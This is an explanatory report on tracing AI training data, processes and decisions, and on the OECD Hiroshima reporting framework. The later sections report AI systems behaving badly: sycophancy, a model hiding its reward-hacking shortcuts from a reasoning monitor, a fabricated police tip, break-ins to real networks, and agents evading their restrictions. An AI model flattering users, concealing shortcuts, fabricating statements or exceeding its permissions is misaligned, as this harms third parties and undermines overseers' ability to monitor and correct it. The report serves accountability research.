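A cryptographic hash is a short string that a program computes from a file, and any change to the file produces a completely different hash. Under SHA-256, a common method, the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" has a hash that begins d7a8fbb3. With a full stop at the end, the hash begins ef537f25. A hash can't be reversed to reveal an unknown photograph, but anyone who has the photograph can compute its hash and look it up.

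Hashes matter especially for a dataset made of links, because the owner of a website can replace the picture at an address without changing the list. Once the original picture is gone, a developer cannot tell from the address alone what the model was trained on.

The licence field is often unreliable. The Data Provenance Initiative, a research group that investigates where AI training data come from, audited more than 1,800 text datasets in 2023. It found that licences on popular hosting sites were missing in over 70 per cent of cases and wrong in more than half. A developer who copied those entries would have a record that looked complete but would not know what it was allowed to use. In 2024 the group audited the permissions of some 14,000 web domains and found that many had begun to forbid AI training within the previous year, which is one reason to record the date.

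Suppose now that a woman finds herself in the background of one of the bird photographs and asks for its removal. The company computes the photo's hash and finds it in versions 1.0 and 1.1 of the dataset. A later privacy filter excluded it from version 2.0. The company then looks up its three models:

| Model | Training data | Built on | Affected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wren | Version 1.0 | Nothing earlier | Yes |
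| Robin | Version 2.0 | Wren | Yes, through Wren |
| Heron | Version 2.0 | Nothing earlier | Apparently not |

Robin is easy to overlook because its own training data were clean. But it started from Wren's weights, so the company also needs to record which model each new one was built from. The many models built from Stable Diffusion 1.5 are affected in the same way. Heron is only "apparently" unaffected because version 2.0 might contain a cropped copy of the photo with a different hash. The company would also need a perceptual search to rule that out.

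Software can produce some of these records automatically. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a prototype that trains a model on request and issues a signed list of hashes for the dataset, settings and finished model. Outsiders can use this list to detect later tampering. So far the prototype handles only fairly simple models for images and tables.

### How much developers disclose

Outsiders rarely see records of this kind for the most widely used models. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a yearly assessment by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on what they disclose about their main model. The third and latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), gave 13 companies an average of about 41 points out of 100, down from 58 the year before. The fall is hard to interpret because the researchers had replaced more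 than half of the questions and made others stricter.

The scores on training data are lower still. "Data acquisition" covers twelve questions about where the data came from, and "data properties" five about their size, languages, subject matter and availability to outsiders:

| Company | Data acquisition | Data properties |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | 92% | 0% |
| Writer | 58% | 40% |
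| Google | 33% | 0% |
| Meta | 33% | 20% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek | 17% | 20% |
| Amazon | 17% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% |
| Midjourney, Mistral, xAI | 0% | 0% |
| *Average of all 13* | *31%* | *15%* |

Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta let anyone download their models' weights, yet they disclose little about the data.

Even a high score on the index would not have exposed the LAION problem. For most kinds of data, a company could fully answer the index's question about its five largest sources without knowing that one image in six million was illegal. It could also write the training data summaries that California and the European Union now require by law without knowing this. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that such summaries also leave out the practices and reasoning behind a dataset. Companies also describe their data sources in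 the OECD's questionnaire, but in their own words.

A few developers go much further and publish all their training data. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, releases this data with its OLMo language models. Its search tool, OLMoTrace, launched in 2025, highlights passages in a model's answer that appear word for word in the training data and links to the documents containing them, all within seconds. If the model gives a wrong date for a battle, a user may find a web page with the same mistake. The match proves that the page was in the data, but the model may have picked up the error elsewhere. The tool will also miss a source that the model has paraphrased.

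### Proof of training data

Outsiders must trust what the developer of a closed model tells them about its data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) cites research showing that tests of the finished model cannot reliably confirm or rule out that the developer used a particular record. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to make developers commit to their data in advance.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, call this "proof-of-training-data". Their method has four steps.

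1. The developer hashes every item in the dataset and combines the hashes, with a random number, into a single *seed*. The seed fixes both the model's random starting weights and the order in which it will see the data.
2. During training, the developer saves a copy of the weights at regular intervals. These copies are called checkpoints.
3. The developer gives the verifier the data, the training code and the checkpoints.
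4. The verifier recomputes the seed, runs quick tests on all the checkpoints, and then repeats the training between some of them to see whether it arrives at the same weights.

The seed prevents a developer from making up a more respectable dataset afterwards. Changing one letter of one document would change the seed, and the completely different data order that resulted would no longer match the checkpoints.

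The quick tests use the fact that a model briefly remembers what it has just seen. For a passage *d* and a checkpoint *W*, Choi and her colleagues define memorisation as

*M*(*d*, *W*) = average loss on unseen text − loss on *d*

where loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. If the average loss on unseen text is 3.2 and the loss on the passage is 2.9, then *M* is 0.3. It should be near zero before the model trains on the passage, jump at the next checkpoint and then slowly fade. In experiments with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the jump on average came at the right checkpoint. When the researchers faked checkpoints by blending the weights of two real ones, the jump was missing.

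This test can't detect secret extra data, because the verifier has no passages to test. To detect it, the verifier has to repeat parts of the training. The resulting weights never match the originals exactly, because chips introduce tiny differences, so the verifier accepts a small deviation.

How well this works depends on how widely the developer spread the hidden data. Suppose a training run has 100 segments and the verifier repeats five at random. The chance of picking at least one segment with enough hidden data to notice is about 97 per cent if half the segments contain that much, but only 5 per cent if one does. A large addition to one segment may still be detectable because it changes the weights unusually far between two checkpoints. Choi and colleagues concede that a modest addition to a few segments would escape detection.

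A determined developer might also cheat in the code. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives the example of a program that appears to train a model but actually overwrites the weights with values hidden in the "data". Rerunning the program would reproduce the expected weights exactly, so the verifier also has to inspect the code.

### Costs and limits in 2026

Choi and colleagues estimate that the quick tests would add 1.3 per cent to the computing cost of training. For a run that cost $100 million, this would be $1.3 million, and repeating five segments in 100 would add about $5 million. The verifier would also need hardware similar to the developer's. Other methods need far more computing. *SciCheck*, published in November 2026, takes 1.7 to 2.3 times the computing time of a complete retraining because it includes a full training run of its own. That figure is for a model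 with 300,000 parameters (another word for weights), while large language models have billions.

A bigger obstacle than price is that the method of Choi and colleagues misses small additions to the training data. They say it cannot yet detect copyright violations, and a thousand illegal images among billions would be far too few for it to detect. It can support a claim such as "we trained mainly on these books and websites", but not "we used none of your photographs".

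The method also does not work for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task, because nobody can hash data that do not exist yet. Wan and colleagues note that developers have been shifting towards this kind of training, so the method covers a shrinking part of the training of leading models.

Its other drawback is that the developer must show the verifier its data, code and weights. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), which first sketched the approach, proposes running the checks on a computer cluster that both sides would have to trust, with no outside connection or permanent storage. The verifier would hold only hashes, the developer would load the matching files, and the cluster would report whether the checks had succeeded.

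Cryptographers hope to do without such a machine by using zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs. However, *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier system took about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a modest image network. At that speed, proving the 18,000 steps of the GPT-2 experiment by Choi and colleagues one after another would take more than six months.

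Liang and colleagues avoid the problem by having the developer prove how a finished model scored on test questions. The developer commits to the model before the auditor chooses the questions. Computing the proof took 131 seconds for the main operations of a model with 13 billion parameters. The method could stop a company from submitting a specially prepared model for an audit, but it doesn't show which data the company used.

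As of late 2026, proof-of-training-data is still a research topic. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey from June, describes the cryptographic versions as early prototypes. A developer could still start recording hashes now, which costs little. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) outlines a training ledger with one hash for the complete list of documents and another for each checkpoint. The design hashes the documents' ID numbers, so it would reveal changes to the text only if each number depends on the document's content. If a developer lodged such hashes with an outside body before training, it could not later change the record undetected, even if checking the whole run were still too expensive.

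### Secrecy, copyright and privacy

One reason companies keep training data to themselves is competition. A carefully chosen dataset is expensive to build, and a rival who could download it would save the effort. IBM's full marks show that a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business, but IBM sells mainly to other firms, which may insist on knowing what they are buying. A company with a popular chatbot may gain less from disclosure and lose more. This is an argument against publishing the data, but hardly one against keeping good records or showing them to an auditor under a duty of confidentiality.

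Copyright is a weaker reason for secrecy. Wan and colleagues believe that lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data, and Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. A developer that believes it acted lawfully may still fear years of litigation, especially while the law is unsettled. But accepting that fear as a justification for secrecy would make it harder for people with legitimate claims to discover them.

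The privacy argument is the hardest to answer, because publication can harm people who never agreed to be in a dataset. During LAION's clean-up, Human Rights Watch reported 399 links to pictures that might reveal private information about children. LAION confirmed the problem for only some of them but removed all the matches. Human Rights Watch could find those children because the list was public, which also allowed anyone else to find them.

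Developers could reduce this conflict by publishing hashes instead of the data. A photographer could then check whether her picture was in a dataset without seeing anyone else's, and a child-protection organisation could compare the hashes with its own list. Hashing protects short texts such as phone numbers poorly, since a computer can hash every possible number and see which ones match. Comparing hashes also misses altered copies, so a thorough search would still need someone with access to the files.

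## Tracing processes and decisions: three failures that companies explained afterwards

If a training set contains something illegal, a good dataset record lets investigators find the source. Other faults start with a wrong setting, a test nobody ran or a manager's choice, and investigators can trace them only through records of processes and decisions. Companies seldom publish such records, but they sometimes use them to explain a failure. OpenAI did so in 2025, after it withdrew an overly flattering version of ChatGPT. In October 2026 Google described a training error, and Anthropic described tests in which its models interfered with real websites. Each company wrote its own account and chose what to leave out.

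### OpenAI's flattering update

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from users' reactions and its own monitoring that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's short first explanation, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

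OpenAI published a fuller explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May, a week after the rollout. Its developers had tested many small changes separately and then combined them in one model. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, a score that training pushes the model to increase. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

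The combined model did well in automated tests. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small group of users got the new version while the others kept the old one, and the small group seemed to like it. But some of the experienced staff whom OpenAI asks to talk to each new model before launch reported that this one "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and the company's published Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, discourages it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call."

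The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' ratings, and its A/B tests also rely partly on them, so a model that had learned to win approval through flattery would do well in such a test. The expert testers applied a different standard, so their doubts deserved more weight than their vague wording suggested.

Outsiders could check the behaviour that weekend by talking to ChatGPT. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the behaviour clearly went against the Model Spec. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator said that he had extracted the system prompt before and after the rollback and compared the two versions. Neither could see the test results or the discussion that preceded the release.

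The programmer Simon Willison had criticised OpenAI's first explanation as "relatively thin". Willison (2025) welcomed the second and compared it to a good outage post-mortem, the report engineers write after a service fails. The second explanation is unusually frank, and a company has little reason to invent a story in which it overrules its own testers. But it omits the test scores and the number of testers who had doubts, and it attributes the decision only to "we", without identifying who made it.

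### Google's misplaced penalty

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers read this text, often with the help of other programs, to see whether a model is cheating. A common form of cheating is reward hacking, in which the model gets a high score without doing the task properly. For example, a model asked to repair a program might make it recognise the test questions and print the expected answers.

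*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The model then wrote about shortcuts less, which would reduce the penalty whether or not it also took fewer.

The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. During the run, words related to hacking became 61 per cent rarer in the model's reasoning, while features typical of shortcuts became 26 per cent more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent by the end.

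These percentages are easier to compare as numbers of shortcuts. Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start, and that shortcuts increased by the same 26 per cent as their typical features:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 1,000 | 1,260 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |
| Not mentioned | 112 | 459 |

On this assumption, the number of shortcuts the model mentioned fell by only about 10 per cent. The 61 per cent fall was therefore probably in the number of words, and the model may have written one sentence about a shortcut where it once wrote three. Anyone monitoring only those words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half, although the number of hidden shortcuts had quadrupled.

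Google worked this out from an existing small run that was not part of any production model. It needed the model's reasoning and solutions from different stages of training, and a record of what the penalty covered. It also had a comparable run from after it removed the "thought visibility", which presumably means that whatever assigned the penalty could no longer see the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run. The comparison is good evidence that the penalty caused the model's silence about hacking, though the two runs may also have differed in ways nobody noticed.

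OpenAI offered no such comparison in May 2025. It initially thought that each change might have contributed to the flattery. To find out, it could retrain the model, leaving out one change at a time. If some changes do harm only in combination, the number of tests grows quickly, because ten changes can form 1,023 combinations. Developers need a log of the changes to know what to leave out, though they would still have to run the tests.

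It is unclear how long Google's mistake went unnoticed. Outsiders could repeat the experiment on a model of their own. That would test whether such penalties generally teach models to keep quiet, but not whether Google's run went as described. Outsiders can also test the models that Google has released. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier model, is better than any current one at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when the model came out, because the benchmark that measures it did not exist yet. Only someone with Google's training records could investigate how the model acquired this ability.

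### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, made up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carried them out. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the police. The model filled in the form and claimed to remember someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the page did not describe any suspect.

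Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create an account, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. The instructions did not rule out forms in general. The model was at fault for inventing a witness statement, but the people who wrote the instructions had also left a gap that they could quickly close by rewording them.

Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the model had sent the tip. The police criticised an "unacceptable" two-month delay in detecting and reporting it. Anthropic had kept the records, since it could still quote the message and the instructions word for word, but it seems to have lacked a monitor that would have flagged them in July.

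In this case, an outsider could check part of the story against records the company did not control. The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them, and they then found it in the website's files. The site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to them, as Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports.

The other cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) are harder to check. Claude models used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of their own browsing tool. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. It notified the government agencies affected and briefed the White House, but it does not name the organisations, partly at their request and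 partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are good reasons, but without the names the public has only Anthropic's account of how much harm the models did.

### Test environments that were not secure

The Hiroshima code asks developers to test in "secure environments", which is hard to reconcile with letting a model act on random live websites. Anthropic could have used saved copies of the pages, with forms that send nothing. The test would have been less realistic, but the police would not have received a made-up witness statement.

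More serious failures had come to light that summer. In July, one of OpenAI's models escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found that Claude models had broken into the networks of three organisations, as Defense One's *Anthropic confirms its AI breached 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reports. The models were doing hacking exercises, and their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but they were online. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner.

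Anthropic's earlier search had missed a fourth break-in, which dated from January. Its staff found it in August, in a further set of runs with internet access, while collecting transcripts (complete records of what a model read, wrote and did) for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much wider search that followed. A scan checked about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but Claude never saw the other 98 per cent of the transcripts, and Anthropic was relying on its own model to judge its models' conduct.

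Anthropic could fairly claim to have enabled traceability under the Hiroshima code, since it had the transcript of the January break-in all along. But nobody found the transcript for about seven months, which shows that a company can keep excellent records without knowing what is in them.

Anthropic has published one transcript from these incidents so that others can build on its analysis. Outsiders can use it to judge whether Anthropic describes the model's behaviour fairly, but not whether the search was thorough.

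A similar problem arose in a government test. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on, which was its standard practice at the time. In nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute published its own report on 4 August and has since changed the practice. The G7 did not explain what it meant by "secure environments", so a developer could believe in good faith that a test like this one qualified.

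Anthropic has since added a program that monitors models during tests, described in its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. If a model aggressively probes the test environment, tries to escape from it or unexpectedly gets online, the program blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. After the false tip, Anthropic also switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can show that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

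Companies do not always come forward first. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, reports that outside researchers found about 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki by AI agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. (Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, a competitor.) The agents were supposed only to read the web, but they found a way to write to it and used the wiki to exchange answers and tricks for getting around their restrictions. The researchers believe that OpenAI discovered the posts and stopped the agents. OpenAI has since acknowledged the incident and is working on rules for when and how to disclose such cases. The researchers could find this incident because the agents had posted in public, whereas an error inside a training run, like Google's, leaves nothing for outsiders to find.

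### What a process log must hold

The failures suggest a minimum for process records:

| Record | What it would have shown |
|---|---|
| Every change to the model, with date, author and reason | Which changes OpenAI had combined in the April update |
| The settings of each training run, including what every reward and penalty applies to | That Google's penalty reached the written reasoning |
| Instructions and permissions given to the model | That Claude Haiku 4.5 was free to submit forms |
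| Network access, as measured before each test | That a "simulation" was connected to the internet |
| Transcripts, and copies of the model from several stages of training | When the model's behaviour began to change |

The log has to record what the system did, since plans and instructions can be wrong. The instructions given to Anthropic's models described a simulation, and anyone who later read only those instructions would also have believed that it was one. A small program that tried to open an outside web page before each test and logged the result would have revealed the mistake on the first day.

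A log also needs some independence from the system it covers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting, meant only for internal use, that disabled both the logging and the filters against help with biological weapons on the platforms where contractors rate Claude's answers. This lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, and about 50,000 people had access. One wrong setting had removed the protection and much of the evidence needed to tell whether anyone had misused the gap. If a separate system had recorded every change of settings, someone could have noticed the missing filters within days.

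For incidents, the log should also record when the event happened, when somebody noticed it and when the company told those affected. The police in Philadelphia could then see how many of the 81 days passed before Anthropic noticed the tip and how many it then spent deciding what to do.

### What a release-decision record must hold

A process log shows what a company built and tested, but not why it went ahead. For that, someone has to write down the decision when it is made. OpenAI's account of the April update is the most detailed of the three on this point, and it still leaves gaps:

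| The record should hold | What OpenAI has published |
|---|---|
| The version and what is new in it | Several changes, described in general terms |
| Test results as they looked at the time | Automated tests "generally looked good"; no scores |
| Relevant tests that nobody ran | No launch test for sycophancy |
| Objections, in the objectors' own words | Some testers found the behaviour slightly off |
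| Why the company overruled them | Users in the A/B test liked the model |
| Who approved the release | "We" |
| What would make the company reverse it | Nothing specific |

OpenAI may well have the missing details in its files. An outsider cannot tell.

The results and objections need a date, and nobody should be able to edit them later, because people remember a warning differently once they know how things turned out. OpenAI wrote after the rollback that its testers had been "hinting at something important", but the same remarks may have looked like a matter of taste when they were made. A record from the day of the decision protects both the public, if a company plays down a clear warning, and the manager who overruled a vague one.

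Records of successful releases matter as much as records of failures, because both are needed to judge OpenAI's decision to release the update despite its testers' unease. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If testers had felt uneasy about all five and only one went wrong, their unease was a weak signal, and releasing the update was more defensible than it now appears. If they had felt uneasy only about the one that went wrong, ignoring them was a serious error.

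A decision record should also show which tests could block the release. At OpenAI, safety tests could, but they dealt mostly with malicious users. The company used its tests for problems such as deception mainly to track progress. It has promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block future launches, even when the only evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B test looks good. To know whether OpenAI keeps that promise, outsiders would need to see a decision in which a tester's impression conflicted with good A/B results.

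A developer that classes an update as minor can skip several checks at once, so its files should show who made that decision and why. OpenAI expected the April update to be "fairly subtle" and did not announce it in advance, but later concluded that there is no such thing as a "small" launch. It reserves red-teaming for its most advanced models and for risky new kinds of product, so an update like this probably would not have qualified. The Hiroshima code likewise calls for a transparency report only for "significant" new releases.

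Some managers will object, with reason, that people stop writing frankly if their words may later turn up in court. A tester who fears a lawsuit may mention her doubts only in conversation, but then the person who approves the release may never hear of them. A short form that asks every tester for reservations, and accepts "none" as an answer, would at least make it normal to have some. The company need not publish these forms. It could keep them for investigators and independent auditors, or for a regulator where rules such as those in the EU's code require records. It could also lodge a hash of each form with an outside body on the day of the decision, so that nobody could rewrite an objection unnoticed.

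## Company self-reports: the OECD reporting framework

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each decided when to explain their failures and which questions to answer. The OECD's reporting framework limits that choice. It is a public questionnaire on how organisations apply the Hiroshima code, with the same questions for everyone and a new report due each year.

*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) traces the OECD's Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) reporting framework to a G7 declaration made in Trento in March 2024. The OECD tested a draft that summer. Participants found some questions repetitive and some terms unclear, and worried about what would happen to sensitive information, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued report on the pilot phase*. Version 1 followed in February 2025 and version 2.0 on 28 May 2026.

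### The questions on Action 1

The first version, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 questions in seven sections, and organisations answer nearly all of them in their own words. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* has 31 numbered questions, many of them with boxes to tick and further questions attached. This is how both versions treat Action 1:

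| Part of Action 1 | Version 1 (2025) | Version 2.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing, for example red-teaming | 1c: how the organisation tests a system before it leaves development | 2: boxes for internal and for independent third-party red-teaming |
| Independent external testing | 1f: whether and how it uses independent outside expertise | 2: also whether an AI safety institute took part |
| Secure environments | 2c: when it tests in them, "if at all", and how | 8: boxes for 15 measures, including limits on internet access |
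| Several checkpoints | 1b: practices "throughout the AI lifecycle" | 2 and 7: practices before and after release, and at each stage |
| Traceability of datasets | No direct question; 2d covers data quality and bias, 3d sources | No direct question; 7B covers data quality, 18 sources |
| Traceability of processes | No question; 4d covers records of the response to incidents | No direct question; 8 and 14A have boxes for logs |
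| Traceability of decisions | No question | No question on records; 2A covers how the organisation decides on a release |

Even on testing, the OECD's questions match the G7 code only loosely. The G7 wants independent external testing, but in question 1f the OECD asks about outside expertise. A company that consulted a professor about its list of risks could answer yes without giving any outsider access to a model.

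The word "traceability" appears in neither version. Question 2d is about data quality, and a company can answer it by describing its filters. Under 3d, the company explains whether it tells others, "as appropriate", where its training data came from, which is different from being able to trace a particular item. The section that contains 3d also doesn't relate to Action 1, according to the OECD's key.

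Question 4d, on whether the organisation documents the steps it takes after an incident, comes closest to covering process records. In OpenAI's case, this would cover the withdrawal of the flattering update, but not the combination of changes that caused the problem or the decision to release the update. A developer that deleted its training logs after every run could answer all 39 questions truthfully without revealing that it had done so.

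Version 2.0 improves most in its questions about deployment decisions. Under 2A, organisations describe who has the authority to deploy a system, what evidence that person needs, who has to sign off, and which safeguards must be in place. These questions cover much of what a release-decision record should hold, but they are about the general procedure, and the OECD does not ask whether anyone records testers' misgivings about a particular update. OpenAI could have described a sensible procedure in April 2025, and a reader would still not have learned that testers had misgivings about one of its updates.

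Organisations can also tick boxes for "audit logging and monitoring" during tests and for logging what AI agents do. Both are useful parts of a process record, though neither covers training runs. On data, an organisation can tick that it uses provenance controls to avoid websites known for large-scale piracy. The same list includes "transformative" data preparation and "non-consumptive" use of data. These phrases come from American arguments about why AI training is lawful, and it is hard to see what either one safeguards.

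Version 2.0 is in one respect a step back on red-teaming, because it drops question 1c, which asked organisations to describe their testing. A company can now tick "internal red teaming" without describing it, although it may add something in a table about the stages of a system's life. Unlike the G7, the OECD defines the term, but it borrowed the definition from computer security: imitating an adversary's attacks "against an enterprise's security posture". Read strictly, this would include tricking the furniture retailer's assistant into revealing a customer's address, but not getting it to give unsafe advice about assembling a cot.

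### What the OECD checks

An organisation that submits a report attests that the report is accurate and true to the best of its knowledge. Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff then confirm that the organisation is based in an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links. They "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions", so a false claim about red-teaming would pass these checks.

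Answering every question is not demanding either. "Not applicable" counts as an answer, and so does a link.

Because the OECD publishes reports in full, organisations have to leave out anything confidential, which excludes most of the evidence that could settle a question about traceability. The OECD reserves the right to request supporting material that is not public, but it is unclear how it would use this material, since it does not assess the substance of the reports.

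Organisations that commit to the code and complete the questionnaire appear under the "HAIP Brand", with their names and logos on the OECD's website. The OECD stresses that this is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance with the code, but customers who see the logo without the disclaimer may well mistake it for an endorsement or a certificate.

There are four grounds for removing an organisation from the brand page:

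- it was not based in an eligible country;
- it has not reported for more than a year;
- it failed to answer a request for a further submission in time;
- it gave information that was not accurate to the best of its knowledge, or acted in a way that did not match its report.

Only the last concerns whether a report is true. Since the OECD does not look for false reports, a journalist, former employee, regulator or rival would have to discover them. The published rules contain no complaints procedure and do not define what counts as a mismatch. For example, a company might report that it tests its models in isolated environments, and then a model gets online because someone misconfigured the network. The company may have acted out of line with its report, or it may have had the policy it described and made a mistake.

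### Looking for a delisting

The OECD does not seem to have removed any organisation from the brand page so far. The appendix to the Brookings study lists the 24 organisations that had reported by late November 2025, and all of them were still on the OECD's public list of reports a year later. This is not quite conclusive, because the OECD could take an organisation off the brand page and leave its report online.

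The OECD has not strictly enforced its annual reporting deadline. Of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025, 16 had submitted a new report by late November 2026. The other nine had all gone more than twelve months without reporting. Amazon was only a few weeks late, but SoftBank and Preferred Networks had last reported in April 2025, and the Israeli developer AI21 Labs in March. The OECD's inconsistent wording may explain this leniency. Under its rules, organisations "must" report every year, but the OECD (2026) only invited them to do so in its launch notice for version 2.0.

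Leniency has some merit while the framework is new and voluntary, because an organisation that loses its listing over a late form may not come back. But the OECD does not delist organisations even for missing a deadline, which anyone can easily check, so the threat of delisting is unlikely to worry a company that has exaggerated its testing.

### Two answers on red-teaming

The reports vary widely in length. By Bogen and colleagues' page counts, the first 24 total 500 pages, with a median of about 18. Microsoft's is the longest, at 60 pages. Anthropic's is ten pages long, much of it taken up by the OECD's questions, and only a German consultancy with fewer than ten employees submitted a shorter one.

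Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers question 1c, on testing, with a single sentence referring the reader to the "Internal and External Risk Assessments" section of the Transparency Hub on the company's website. It gives the same reference for questions about risk practices, metrics, the use of outside experts, and how test results lead to fixes. Of the report's 39 answers, 32 only refer to other pages.

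Relying on links is less evasive than it looks, because Anthropic had made similar promises elsewhere and a single page for all of them is easier to keep correct than several versions. The hub also links to the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its newest model at the time, which is where test results would normally appear. But a company can change its website at any time, so anyone who wants to know in 2027 what Anthropic told the OECD in April 2025 will depend on somebody having saved a copy of the linked pages.

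On secure environments, Anthropic cites a section called "Security During External Testing", which, judging by its title, dealt with tests by outsiders. The false tip to the Philadelphia police came 15 months later, from one of Anthropic's own tests.

Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes how the company red-teams its products and models. Those that Microsoft rates as high-risk go to its AI Red Team, a central group founded in 2018 that is separate from the product teams. For everything else, the people who build a product usually also red-team it, and Microsoft reviews their work before launch. Testers first devise attacks by hand, then use software to try many variations of them.

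Microsoft also measures risks with an automated system. One AI model plays a hostile user, the product responds, and another model rates the exchange according to instructions from human experts. Staff compare these ratings with human ratings and adjust the instructions when the two differ. Microsoft does not report how often they differ, so readers cannot tell how reliable the model's ratings are.

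| A reader may want to know | Anthropic | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Who does the red-teaming? | Link | A central team for high-risk products, product teams for the rest |
| How do they do it? | Link | By hand and with automated tools |
| What do outsiders contribute? | Link | Tests for certain dangerous capabilities, test prompts, advice |
| How many testers, hours and systems? | Link | No figures |
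| What did they find? | Link to a system card | No findings |

Apart from dates, the only numbers in Microsoft's answer to 1c concern the popularity of PyRIT, its free red-teaming tool. More than 2,000 people had starred it on the software site GitHub, and developers had copied it over 200 times. These figures don't measure the safety of Microsoft's products. In a neighbouring answer, the company acknowledges weaknesses in its methods, warning that the science of AI evaluation is still young and that many widely used benchmarks translate poorly to real-world settings.

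Microsoft's answer is more useful to a company that wants to set up a red team, because it explains how to divide the work. Anthropic's links are probably more useful to someone who wants to know whether a particular model is safe, provided they still lead to the right pages. A reader can't tell from either company's report alone whether the testing was any good.

### What researchers made of the first reports

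In September 2025, the OECD published *How are AI developers managing risks?*, an analysis of the 20 reports available by then. The OECD's website now gives the number as 25 because five more reports arrived after the analysis appeared. The analysis compares practices across the seven sections of the questionnaire. Many organisations reported red-teaming and using AI tools in testing, according to the OECD's *G7 HAIP report insights for AI governance and risk management*. Many also combined numerical measures with expert judgement. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, notes that the reports varied widely, partly because the form had so little structure.

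In its press release, the OECD (2025) claimed more than its evidence supported when it said that leading developers were "taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure". The analysts had read companies' own accounts of such steps, but had not established that any company took them or that any system became more secure as a result.

Bogen and colleagues were more sceptical. Their study, by the American think tank the Brookings Institution and the digital-rights organisation the Center for Democracy and Technology, draws on the first 24 reports, a survey with 110 responses, and interviews with companies, civil society groups and people who helped design the framework.

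The most important finding is that the reports contain few numbers. Companies described red-teaming programmes and safety evaluations but rarely gave error rates, benchmark scores or anything else that would show whether these worked. Most also did not distinguish existing practices from those they were planning or trying out. A sentence such as "we conduct adversarial testing across the model lifecycle" could describe an established team or a two-person pilot project.

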